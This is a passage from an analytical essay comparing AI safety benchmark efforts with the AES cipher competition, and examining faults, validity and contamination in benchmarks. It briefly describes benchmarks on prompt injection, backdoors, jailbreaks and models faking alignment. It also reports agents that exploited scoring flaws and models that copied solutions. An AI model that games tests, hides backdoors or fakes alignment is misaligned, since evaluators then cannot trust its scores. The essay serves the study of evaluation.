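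This is a serious objection to copying AES, although Choi makes choosing a cipher sound easier than it was. NIST could not reduce the finalists' security to one number and refused to score them, but cryptographers did agree on what counted as a successful attack. The objection applies more strongly to some benchmarks than to others. AgentDojo's automatic check for successful attacks is fairly close to Choi's idea of a narrow, measurable function, while a benchmark for "harmlessness" is much closer to a standard for good documentation.

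In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Stewart Baker looks at a related field, the standards governments have used to try to test whether whole computer systems are secure. He writes that after sixty years this approach is "at best a partial success".

### Berson's four conditions

The nearest thing to a general recipe comes from a paper about nuclear weapons. Berson wrote his account of AES for a 2019 workshop on nuclear command and communications, where the organisers wanted to know whether the competition held lessons for building a hotline between nuclear powers. He put its success down to four things:

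- **Vision.** NIST knew what it wanted at the end, which was one public algorithm that could protect sensitive government data for decades.
- **Requirements.** It settled the technical interface and the evaluation criteria before it asked for designs.
- **Trust.** Some people at the NSA badly wanted to enter a cipher and measure themselves against the competition. The agency was also advising NIST on the candidates, so its leaders kept it out.
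- **Community.** The competition drew on cryptographers who already knew one another, and its conferences then created a second community.

Berson turned these into questions about the hotline. Could engineers specify the interfaces precisely, and could the parties agree on which criteria mattered most? Could people learn to trust each other when their own intelligence services might regard the hotline as a fair target? Could governments resist subverting the process during the work? He gave a cautious yes only to the question about trust, and only for the cryptographers, because the community would also have to include soldiers and officials from hostile countries. He advised allowing years for the work and holding the meetings on different participants' territory.

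Berson generalised from one success, so he could not show that all four conditions were necessary, but they are still a useful checklist. For benchmarks, the condition about requirements looks like the hardest to meet. NIST fixed the block and key sizes, so any of the fifteen ciphers could have replaced any other. A call for safety benchmarks has to specify which property they should measure, or it will attract entries that measure different things.

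### SafeBench

SafeBench left that choice largely to the entrants. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, ran the competition with money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation. It opened on 25 March 2024 and closed on 25 February 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes*, the original announcement, invited benchmarks in four categories:

| Category | What the Center wanted to encourage |
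|---|---|
| Robustness | Systems that stay reliable under attack or in highly unusual situations |
| Monitoring | Ways to detect malicious use, keep track of predictions and discover unexpected abilities |
| Alignment | Models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify |
| Safety applications | Uses of machine learning against wider risks in how people handle AI systems |

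Benchmarks released before the launch were ineligible. Entrants could submit an existing paper, if it had come out after the launch, or a thorough write-up with source code. By default they had to post their code and data publicly on GitHub, but the Center would decide case by case whether to publish data about dangerous capabilities.

The criteria were public while the competition was open. According to *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an online list of such contests, the judges would consider whether an entry clearly assessed safety, gave fine-grained scores, was appropriately difficult and included code, whether progress on it would be beneficial, and how easily people could evaluate the results. The Center added that benchmarks had to separate safety clearly from general capability, because it did not want to reward progress in capability alone. Unlike NIST, it does not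 seem to have asked future entrants and users to comment on draft criteria.

Nearly one hundred entries came in. The four judges were Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Bo Li of the University of Chicago, Mark Greaves of AI2050, which is a Schmidt Sciences programme, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center itself. They awarded three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000. The results appeared in one of the Center's newsletters, the Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*:

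| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether models can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents resist prompt injection |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How vulnerable models are to backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants, for example through training data |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications |
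| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat a text model's safeguards also work on models that accept images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether researchers can tell from a model's internal workings that it is only pretending to be aligned, using 324 pairs of models |
| SAD | $20,000 | How much models know about themselves and their situation, using over 13,000 questions |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether models can find and correct errors in biology laboratory procedures |

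Most of these benchmarks serve different purposes. AgentDojo tests whether an agent resists prompt injection, and Poser can't replace it because Poser compares methods for detecting deception rather than testing models in the usual sense. Cybench and CVE-Bench come closest to being alternatives, and both won. The judges were deciding which contributions deserved money, whereas NIST had several ciphers that could do the same job and had to choose among them.

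The list also doesn't fully fit the published criteria. Progress on AgentDojo is good because it means agents have become harder to hijack, but a model that improves on Cybench has become better at hacking. The judges must have thought it beneficial to measure a danger accurately, which is reasonable but not quite the same as rewarding benchmarks on which progress would be beneficial. The Center for AI Safety also wrote that the three first-prize winners stood out for their relevance to current safety problems, their applicability to the most advanced models and their "use of large datasets", although Cybench has only forty tasks.

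The Center's announcements don't describe a stage at which outsiders attacked the candidates before the judges decided. The winners were due to be announced two months after the deadline. Anyone could have looked for faults in the entries, since the code was public by default and some entries had circulated as papers for months, but nobody had a particular reason to. A cryptographer who broke an AES candidate could gain a reputation and eliminate a rival. SafeBench paid people for building benchmarks but offered nothing for finding faults in them.

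The organizers also gave few reasons for their choices. Each winner got a short description, mostly of what it contains, and the newsletter doesn't explain why the other ninety or so entries were turned down. This is normal for a prize, since the losing benchmarks remain available and nobody has to use the winners. But a laboratory choosing between Cybench and a losing benchmark of hacking ability could learn almost nothing from the decision. Anthropic and the US and British AI safety institutes had already used Cybench to test leading models before the announcement, so its adoption did not depend on the prize.

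SafeBench was the Center for AI Safety's second attempt. The Center had earlier offered between $100,000 and $500,000 in total for benchmark ideas, with a deadline of August 2023. Entrants could submit a brief write-up without building anything. The money came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. A commenter on the announcement later wrote that the contest had been cancelled, probably because it had lost its funding. By contrast, NIST is a permanent agency, and its competition offered no prize money.

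### BIG-bench, an open collection

An earlier project used an open call to collect many tests, without trying to choose the best one. In 2021, researchers led by a group at Google invited anyone to contribute tests for language models to BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark). Contributors submitted tasks through GitHub, where reviewers discussed them publicly using posted criteria that included correctness, difficulty and novelty. Contributors whose tasks were accepted became co-authors on the resulting paper. When the paper came out in 2022, the collection had 204 tasks and about 450 authors from 132 institutions.

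Most BIG-bench tasks test general abilities such as arithmetic, linguistics and common sense. Some concern social bias, but BIG-bench was never mainly a safety benchmark. It matters here because its review was more open than SafeBench's and it attracted hundreds of people with much the same reward NIST had offered, professional credit.

BIG-bench tasks did not compete with each other. Reviewers asked whether a task was good enough, not whether it was better than another on the same subject. BIG-bench could therefore accept a sound task alongside a better one, whereas in the AES competition a sound cipher such as CAST-256 could lose to a better one. The organisers later picked 24 tasks for BIG-bench Lite, mainly because the whole collection was expensive to run. Humanity's Last Exam, a more recent test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, also gathered its questions from many contributors.

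### AILuminate, a benchmark built by consensus

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium, brought people together to build a safety benchmark, AILuminate, rather than choosing among finished ones. It developed AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation, another nonprofit. MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a widely used set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, and its board includes people from universities and from large and small companies.

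*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (April 2024) describes a first draft of the benchmark, with 43,090 test items made from templates. It reports results for more than a dozen unnamed chat models and invites researchers and engineers to join the working group. The full version, released within a year, tests whether a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a single message in twelve categories, from violent crime and weapons of mass destruction to defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the first AI safety benchmark developed through an open process with participants from many fields.

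Anyone could join the working group, though most members were researchers and engineers. It split into eight workstreams with volunteer leaders and made design decisions, such as which hazards to cover, by consensus. MLCommons's contractors made most of the decisions about business and infrastructure. People who disagreed about the design had to argue their case inside the group, whereas in the AES competition they could have submitted a rival design for others to compare.

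In the one real selection contest, MLCommons chose companies to write the prompts. It put out a worldwide call for expressions of interest and also approached some organisations directly. It shortlisted six of more than 25 candidates, asked each for a full proposal and an interview, and then narrowed the list to three. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals on the organisation's strength and communication, the strength of the proposal, previous work, method and cost, and combined the scores in a weighted average. A seventh member ran the process without scoring. After a second interview, MLCommons considered both the scores and the interviewers' impressions.

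MLCommons used weighted scoring, which NIST had refused to use on ciphers, to help choose the people who wrote AILuminate's prompts. This was probably less contentious because a supplier is easier to replace than a standard. The scoring also took place within MLCommons, where outsiders couldn't argue over the weights.

The grades show what kind of standard AILuminate is meant to be. A system's score, *S*, is the percentage of its answers that violate the rules. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

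*S*\* = *S*<sub>system</sub> / *S*<sub>reference</sub>

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and are fairly open for anyone to use, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. A system gets "Very Good" if *S*\* is 0.5 or less, "Good" between 0.5 and 1.5, "Fair" from 1.5 up to 3, and "Poor" at 3 or more. "Excellent" is the only absolute grade, and requires violations in no more than about 0.1% of answers.

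Suppose the reference system gives harmful answers 2% of the time and another model does so 5% of the time. The second model's *S*\* is 2.5, which is "Fair". If the small open models improve and the reference falls to 1%, the same model's *S*\* rises to 5 and its grade drops to "Poor", although the model itself has not changed. This keeps pressure on developers. It also makes grades relative to what others can currently do, so a buyer would be wrong to read "Good" as "safe enough".

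Outsiders can inspect only part of the benchmark. MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts secret for the official test. It also keeps secret which AI models judge the answers and how it combines their verdicts, so that developers cannot tune their systems to those judges. Publishing these details would let critics find errors in the judging but would also help developers cheat, a conflict NIST did not face with ciphers. The AI judges do make errors, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade.

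Ghosh and colleagues also include an appendix that lists ways the benchmark could go wrong, possible safeguards, and whether MLCommons had adopted each one. For example, MLCommons had told suppliers to avoid publicly available sources, but had not searched the web to check whether any of the prompts were already there. NIST similarly required designers in the AES competition to disclose every weakness they knew of. Ghosh and colleagues concede that AILuminate's development had no public comment period, which they call a common part of making global policy. MLCommons did use feedback on the 2024 draft, but NIST had invited public comment at every stage of the AES competition.

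AILuminate has since become a family of benchmarks. MLCommons publishes grades for English and French, and is preparing versions in other languages. A draft benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, measures how much less safe a system becomes under attack. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) released a method for classifying such attacks, as a basis for more consistent tests. Another group within the project is working on standards for agents, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. A consortium can keep extending its work, whereas the AES competition ended once NIST had chosen a cipher.

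### A taskforce to set rules for evaluations

The remaining counterpart is only a proposal, and it would produce standards for evaluations rather than pick a benchmark. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that could pose large-scale risks. When the proposal appeared, no other jurisdiction required this, and there were no agreed standards for doing it well. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) suggest in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that a vetted group of independent researchers should write such standards and keep them up to date.

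They want evaluations to have four qualities. Internal validity means a result is true of the test itself and does not come from a quirk such as the wording of a question. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. They criticise Meta on this point for testing whether its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests without considering that users could cheaply remove its safeguards. Reproducibility means the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, and portability means different organisations can easily run the evaluation on their own equipment.

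These standards would make sensible published criteria for a competition between benchmarks, but Paskov and colleagues would accept any evaluation that met them, including tests by human experts. They warn that rigid standards could do harm in such a young field, and that contamination may make a benchmark less reliable over time, so they want a body that can keep revising its rules. NIST had good reason to want a stable standard, since a cipher that changed every year would be useless to people who had built it into their hardware.

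The taskforce could sit within either of two bodies created by the AI Act. The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts already has the job of helping develop evaluation methods. The Advisory Forum can set up subgroups, and its permanent members include the European standards organisation CEN, which has a cooperation agreement with its international counterpart. Either body would give the taskforce a link to a regulator, which SafeBench and MLCommons lack. Under the Act, European officials can demand safety measures, take a model off the market or impose fines, and evaluation results could plausibly lead them to do so.

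### Which parts of the AES process each one has

The AES competition had all six elements below. The entries for AILuminate are the hardest to decide, because its only contest was between suppliers of prompts.

| | SafeBench | BIG-bench | AILuminate | GPAI taskforce (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria published first | Yes, but apparently not put out for comment | Yes | No contest between benchmarks; supplier criteria reported afterwards | Would write criteria for evaluations |
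| Open submission | Yes | Yes | Open working group; open call for suppliers | No, vetted experts |
| Public attack on candidates | None organised | Public review of each task | Feedback on a draft; no formal comment period | No candidates |
| Elimination in rounds | No | No | Suppliers only: over 25, then 6, then 3 | No candidates |
| Published reasons | Brief, for winners only | Public review discussions | Design explained in detail, apart from the secret parts | No candidates |
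| One adopted standard | No, eight winners | No, 204 tasks | Intended as one, but voluntary | One set of rules, many evaluations |

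## What would it mean to break a benchmark?

An attack on an AES candidate was easy to judge because everyone knew that, to count, it had to take less work than trying every key. Benchmarks have no such standard. Critics have found many faults in them. Some are as easy to demonstrate as the attack on MAGENTA, but others depend on what people mean by a word such as "bias".

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, come close to defining a break. They study benchmarks for AI agents and argue that a result is sound only if two equivalences hold:

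the agent has the skill ⇔ the agent completes the task ⇔ the scoring program records a pass

They call the first equivalence task validity and the second outcome validity. For any one task, a single counterexample refutes them, such as an agent that succeeds without the skill or a correct solution that the scoring program rejects. But the makers of a benchmark usually claim more than this. They also claim that the skill is the one they named the benchmark after, and that it matters outside the test. Those claims are harder to refute:

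| Fault | What would demonstrate it | How conclusive that is |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | A proof, calculation or reliable source that contradicts the key | Conclusive where experts agree on the answer |
| Scoring rule that accepts bad solutions or rejects good ones | A bad solution that passes, or a good one that fails | Usually conclusive, unless people disagree about what the task required |
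| Credit without the skill | A system that plainly lacks the skill but scores well | As conclusive as an attack on a cipher |
| Score that mostly tracks general capability | Comparisons across many models and benchmarks | Suggestive |
| No shown link to real harm | A search for evidence that finds none | Open, because someone may still find the evidence |

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

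Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions on subjects from mathematics to ancient languages. The University of Sydney (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed to it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an open call with a prize pool and several stages of review. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer.

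That filter made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the filter. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. These figures are invented, and reviewers could still catch the errors afterwards. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

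The Decoder was reporting an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse combined AI analysis with human review and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. The exam's makers then checked a health-related subset themselves. Experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% under a different way of counting.

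Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several AI models tried to solve it eight times. A second group of experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions as released and corrected 1,143, but could not settle the remaining 689.

Some of the 1,143 corrections changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores, so not all of them fixed false answers. We can estimate the share of questions whose wording or answer the auditors changed from the models' results. On those questions, GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 percentage points, while its score on the whole text-only exam rose by 9.95. If no other scores changed, those questions made up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of the exam. Most of the other models' results give nearly the same figure.

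Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose models were among those they tested. They also used models' answers as evidence of which questions were wrong, which could have made the corrected exam easier for models. But experts made the final decisions, and the team published every correction, so readers can check them.

Even an answer key can be a matter of interpretation, as one correction shows. The question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The task was to say how often the second model would accept a draft if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory, though an engineer might have defended the original.

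How far experts could agree also varied by subject. The auditors found the wording sound in more than 92% of the mathematics questions that failed the first check, but in only 30% of the physics questions that failed it. They marked most of the remaining physics questions as uncertain rather than wrong.

### Software tests that misjudge the answer

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, for flaws, and kept 500.

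By early 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI looked into whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

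- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. One test looked for a function with a specific name that the bug report never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, although the tests came from a repair that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Choosing these problems also made OpenAI more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on lenient tests, which found that agents could pass 5.2% of the problems with incorrect repairs, and that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

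Analysts disagreed about how bad the benchmark was. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, once described the error rate as relatively low. Its current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, carries the label "Flawed" but still gives the earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10%.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because of these faults and partly because of contamination. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which engineers and AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed separately. Someone outside the company had also audited the benchmark and described the results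 in a post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

| Auditor of SWE-bench Pro | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement | 286 suspicious tasks | 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark |
| Engineers, five per task | The same 286 | 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark |
| Independent auditor | The whole set | 15–24% unsolvable |

The independent auditor counted only impossible tasks, so its figure would leave out tests that accept bad solutions. But OpenAI's two groups reviewed the same tasks and still differed by 49 tasks. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

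They differed because deciding whether a task is broken takes judgement. Anyone can run a repair and see that it works and that the tests reject it. Someone then has to decide whether a competent programmer could have worked out the missing requirement from the surrounding code, and the cryptographers who attacked MAGENTA didn't have to make that kind of decision.

### High scores without the skill

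Part of τ-bench tests whether an AI agent can handle requests from airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response is to leave the booking alone. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35%.

This is the closest benchmarks come to a cipher attack, because anyone can repeat the experiment, and an agent that does nothing lacks customer service skill however that skill is defined. It also suggests a partial yardstick, that a benchmark score should at least beat what a system without the skill can get, just as an attack on a cipher has to beat exhaustive search. Many safety benchmarks need this check, because a model that refuses every request looks perfectly safe on a test that counts only harmful answers.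 AgentDojo guards against this by also reporting how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks, wrote a checklist of such faults, and applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, and seven had problems with outcome validity. All ten had incomplete reports, eight of which didn't mention weaknesses in the benchmark's design. The worst case was SWE-Lancer, in which agents earn imaginary fees for real programming jobs. It did not properly isolate agents from its tests, so an agent could have scored 100% without completing any jobs.

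The faults could push scores in either direction:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics chips | Tests tried too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | Lenient matching, and an AI judge whose accuracy nobody had checked | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting flaws in web applications | Some failed attacks counted as successes | 33 points too high before repair |
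| OSWorld, browser tasks | Operating a computer | Real websites had changed since its release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

CVE-Bench, one of the SafeBench winners, measures a dangerous ability, so the fault in it made agents look more dangerous than they were. The same kind of fault in a test of good behaviour would make agents look safer than they are.

A benchmark can contain a shortcut that no model took. The SWE-Lancer fault made a perfect score possible, but that doesn't show that the published scores were false. To find out, someone has to read the records of what each agent did. This happened with SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects'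 records. An attack on a cipher needs no second step, because the designers claimed that no such attack existed.

### Scores that measure something else

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that many safety benchmarks ranked models in much the same order as tests of general capability did. A developer could improve its scores on such benchmarks simply by building a more capable model. The title refers to presenting this ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

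In a later and much broader study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which were meant to measure safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the property each was supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias or privacy, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Before the analysis they dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models scored too much alike and four because the answer format had distorted the scores.

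Two benchmarks that measure the same property should usually agree. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge agreed with others of their kind, but those labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the ability to detect unsafe content often did not, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other.

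BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how this can happen. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at reasoning. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias companies report when they release a model.

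Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they had the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI judge, than if they were supposed to measure the same property. In one analysis, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing an intended property.

These comparisons don't always count against a benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, fitted its own label much better than any of the capability labels they tried. They also warn against treating low agreement among safety benchmarks as proof of bad design, since properties such as bias may have several parts that do not rise and fall together.

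A high correlation with capability isn't necessarily a fault either. If more capable models were better at spotting planted instructions, a perfect test of that ability would track capability too. We can't distinguish such a test from a mislabelled reasoning test by the numbers alone. The argument about BBQ is persuasive because anyone can read the questions and see how poor reasoning would lead to the same wrong answer as bias.

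### The missing link to harm

People care about safety scores because they hope that a model with a better score will do less damage. Few benchmark papers come close to testing this. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and selected 445 for experts to read in full. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in these papers used complete real-world tasks. Only 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

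Most of these benchmarks were not about safety, so the figures do not measure how well safety benchmarks predict harm. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at those conferences. Even a realistic test does not show that people who use a low-scoring model come to more harm.

To show that a benchmark's scores predict real harm, researchers would have to compare models' scores before release with the damage people later did with them. This would be difficult even for common harms, because a popular model will be involved in more incidents than an obscure one with the same score, developers add safeguards after release, and criminals do not report which model they used. For catastrophes, the comparison may be impossible, because the purpose of the test is to prevent even a single one. A critic can therefore point out that nobody has established the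 link, but the benchmark's makers may have no experiment that could test it.

### How many faults are too many?

One successful attack was enough to break a cipher, but one faulty item in a benchmark of 500 changes a score by at most 0.2 points. Auditors therefore report an error rate, and nobody has agreed on how high a rate should disqualify a benchmark. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Pro at about 30%, but *Nature* published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2026, after FutureHouse had reported a similar rate for two of the exam's subjects.

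The rate of errors does not even determine how misleading the scores are. Let *ρ* be the share of faulty items, *a* a model's success rate on the sound ones and *f* the rate at which it gets credit on the faulty ones. Its score is:

*S* = (1 − *ρ*)*a* + *ρf*

If *f* is the same for every model, the faults shift and compress the scores but don't change the ranking. This is roughly what happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Zhai and colleagues report that seven models' scores rose by between 7.8 and 11.5 points after the corrections. The models' order stayed the same, except that the corrections broke one tie. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On τ-bench, by contrast, an agent that did nothing got full credit on exactly the tasks that caused the problem, and it scored higher than a real agent.

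The tolerable error therefore depends on how the score is used. Someone choosing the best of seven models could have used the original exam and picked the same one, but a regulator who required a fixed score could have made the wrong decision about a model that scored close to it.

### Repairs, and the lack of a security margin

Needing a repair can end a cryptographic design's chances of selection, as happened with HAWK. Benchmarks are easier to salvage, because their makers can correct or delete a bad item and keep the rest, and can replace a faulty scoring program without writing new tasks. Zhu and colleagues, for example, repaired the checks in CVE-Bench, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

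But repairs often miss errors. BIRD tests whether models can turn questions in English into database queries, and Zhu and colleagues cited its reporting as an example for others to follow. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD's 1,534 development tasks, which found errors in 68 (34%). BIRD's makers had reviewed the benchmark themselves, but the update they released in November 2025 changed only 21 of those 68 tasks. SWE-bench Verified also kept many faults after three engineers had checked each problem.

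Finding errors is at least getting easier. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that uses statistics to find questions that an unusual number of models get wrong, then has a language model explain what might be wrong with them. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged had demonstrable flaws. That figure does not measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

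Once the makers repair a benchmark, old and new scores are no longer directly comparable, so someone has to run the older models again.

Benchmarks have no equivalent of a cipher's security margin. Attacks on versions with fewer rounds showed the public how close cryptanalysts had come to breaking the full cipher. Checking a random sample of benchmark items can similarly show roughly how common wrong answer keys could be. If auditors examine 200 random items and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate in the whole benchmark is below about 1.5%.

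This works because each wrong answer key affects only one item. A flaw in the scoring program can affect every item at once, as in SWE-Lancer, and checking items one by one may not reveal it. Analysts also have no reduced version of the benchmark that could give early warning of such a flaw, so a benchmark may look sound until someone finds a way to get full marks.

### Arguing for validity without a yardstick

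Psychologists have long had the same problem. They can't observe personality directly, so they have nothing certain to compare a personality test with. Since the 1950s they have dealt with this by collecting several kinds of evidence and arguing from all of them together. Bean and colleagues recommend the same approach for benchmarks. Applied to a test of prompt injection, it would raise questions like these:

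| Kind of evidence | Question for a prompt-injection benchmark |
|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover all the important kinds of attack? |
| Ecological | Do the simulated inboxes resemble real ones? |
| Predictive | Do agents with better scores resist attacks better after release? |
| Convergent | Does it rank agents in the same order as other prompt-injection tests? |
| Discriminant | Does it rank them differently from tests of general capability? |

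On this view, a benchmark does not need to pass one decisive test. A low correlation with another benchmark is a reason to look more closely, and a different kind of evidence may explain it. NIST also had to weigh several kinds of evidence to judge the AES finalists' security.

Cryptographers could always have ended the argument with a working attack on full Rijndael, which would have overridden everything in its favour. But when a benchmark's validity is questioned because it disagrees with another test, its defenders can usually reply that the property has several parts, or that the other test is the bad one. Desai and colleagues explain that this is hard to rule out because few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, whereas psychologists traditionally compare a new test with one they have already validated. Their own study compares each benchmark with a group of others, which reduces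 the risk of relying on a single bad one but doesn't help if most of the group share the same fault.

Experts can also disagree about how good the evidence is. Two trained reviewers independently answered the same set of questions about 46 of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, even though many of the questions were simply about what a paper contained.

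Checklists make such arguments easier to examine. Bean and colleagues want authors to publish a completed checklist with each benchmark and explain every item they skipped. Some authors have begun doing something similar. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies Zhu and colleagues' checklist to a new benchmark for AI research agents, and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the benchmark's main gap. The authors are assessing their own work, as cipher designers did in the disclosures NIST required, but critics at least know which claims to attack.

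## Can a benchmark be public and still measure anything?

Auditors found the faults in Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro because the makers had published the questions and tests, but developers can also train on published questions and tests. The AES competition didn't face this conflict, since NIST could publish a cipher in full without weakening it.

### Why openness cost AES nothing

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy, so that no harm would result if the enemy got hold of it. The modern version of this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

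Under the principle, only the key has to stay secret, and a key is easier to protect and replace than a cipher's design. Millions of devices may share one cipher, so its design will probably get out, and replacing it means changing the software or hardware in all of them. A key is a short string of bits, so each user can have a different one, and anyone who suspects a leak can quickly generate another.

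When NIST posted the AES candidates, it gave away nothing that would later protect anyone's data, because a bank that adopted Rijndael afterwards picked its own keys. Cryptanalysts studied the cipher in detail for two years, and their work could only reveal weaknesses it already had.

A benchmark's design and its secret are largely the same thing. Analysts need to see the test items to find wrong answers and judge whether the test measures what it should, but developers must not train on them. New items also take much longer to make than a new cipher key. The British government's hardest hacking test for AI, for example, took five months to build.

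### How test items get into training data

Developers train language models on much of the internet, including the files of public benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several other ways that test questions get into training data. The same questions appear in blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions. Question sets used in later training may closely imitate a benchmark, and some developers deliberately include test items to raise their scores. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because paraphrases remain.

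Outsiders can rarely show that a model is free of contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method that works reliably for every kind of contamination, every stage of training and every level of access to the model.

Researchers can sometimes show that a benchmark has leaked into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, let it keep writing after its answer, and checked whether it produced other questions from the same benchmark. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced both the complete question and the reference answer, neither of which was in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash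 solved one programming problem and then wrote out the next four in order, including the misspelling "examble" from the original.

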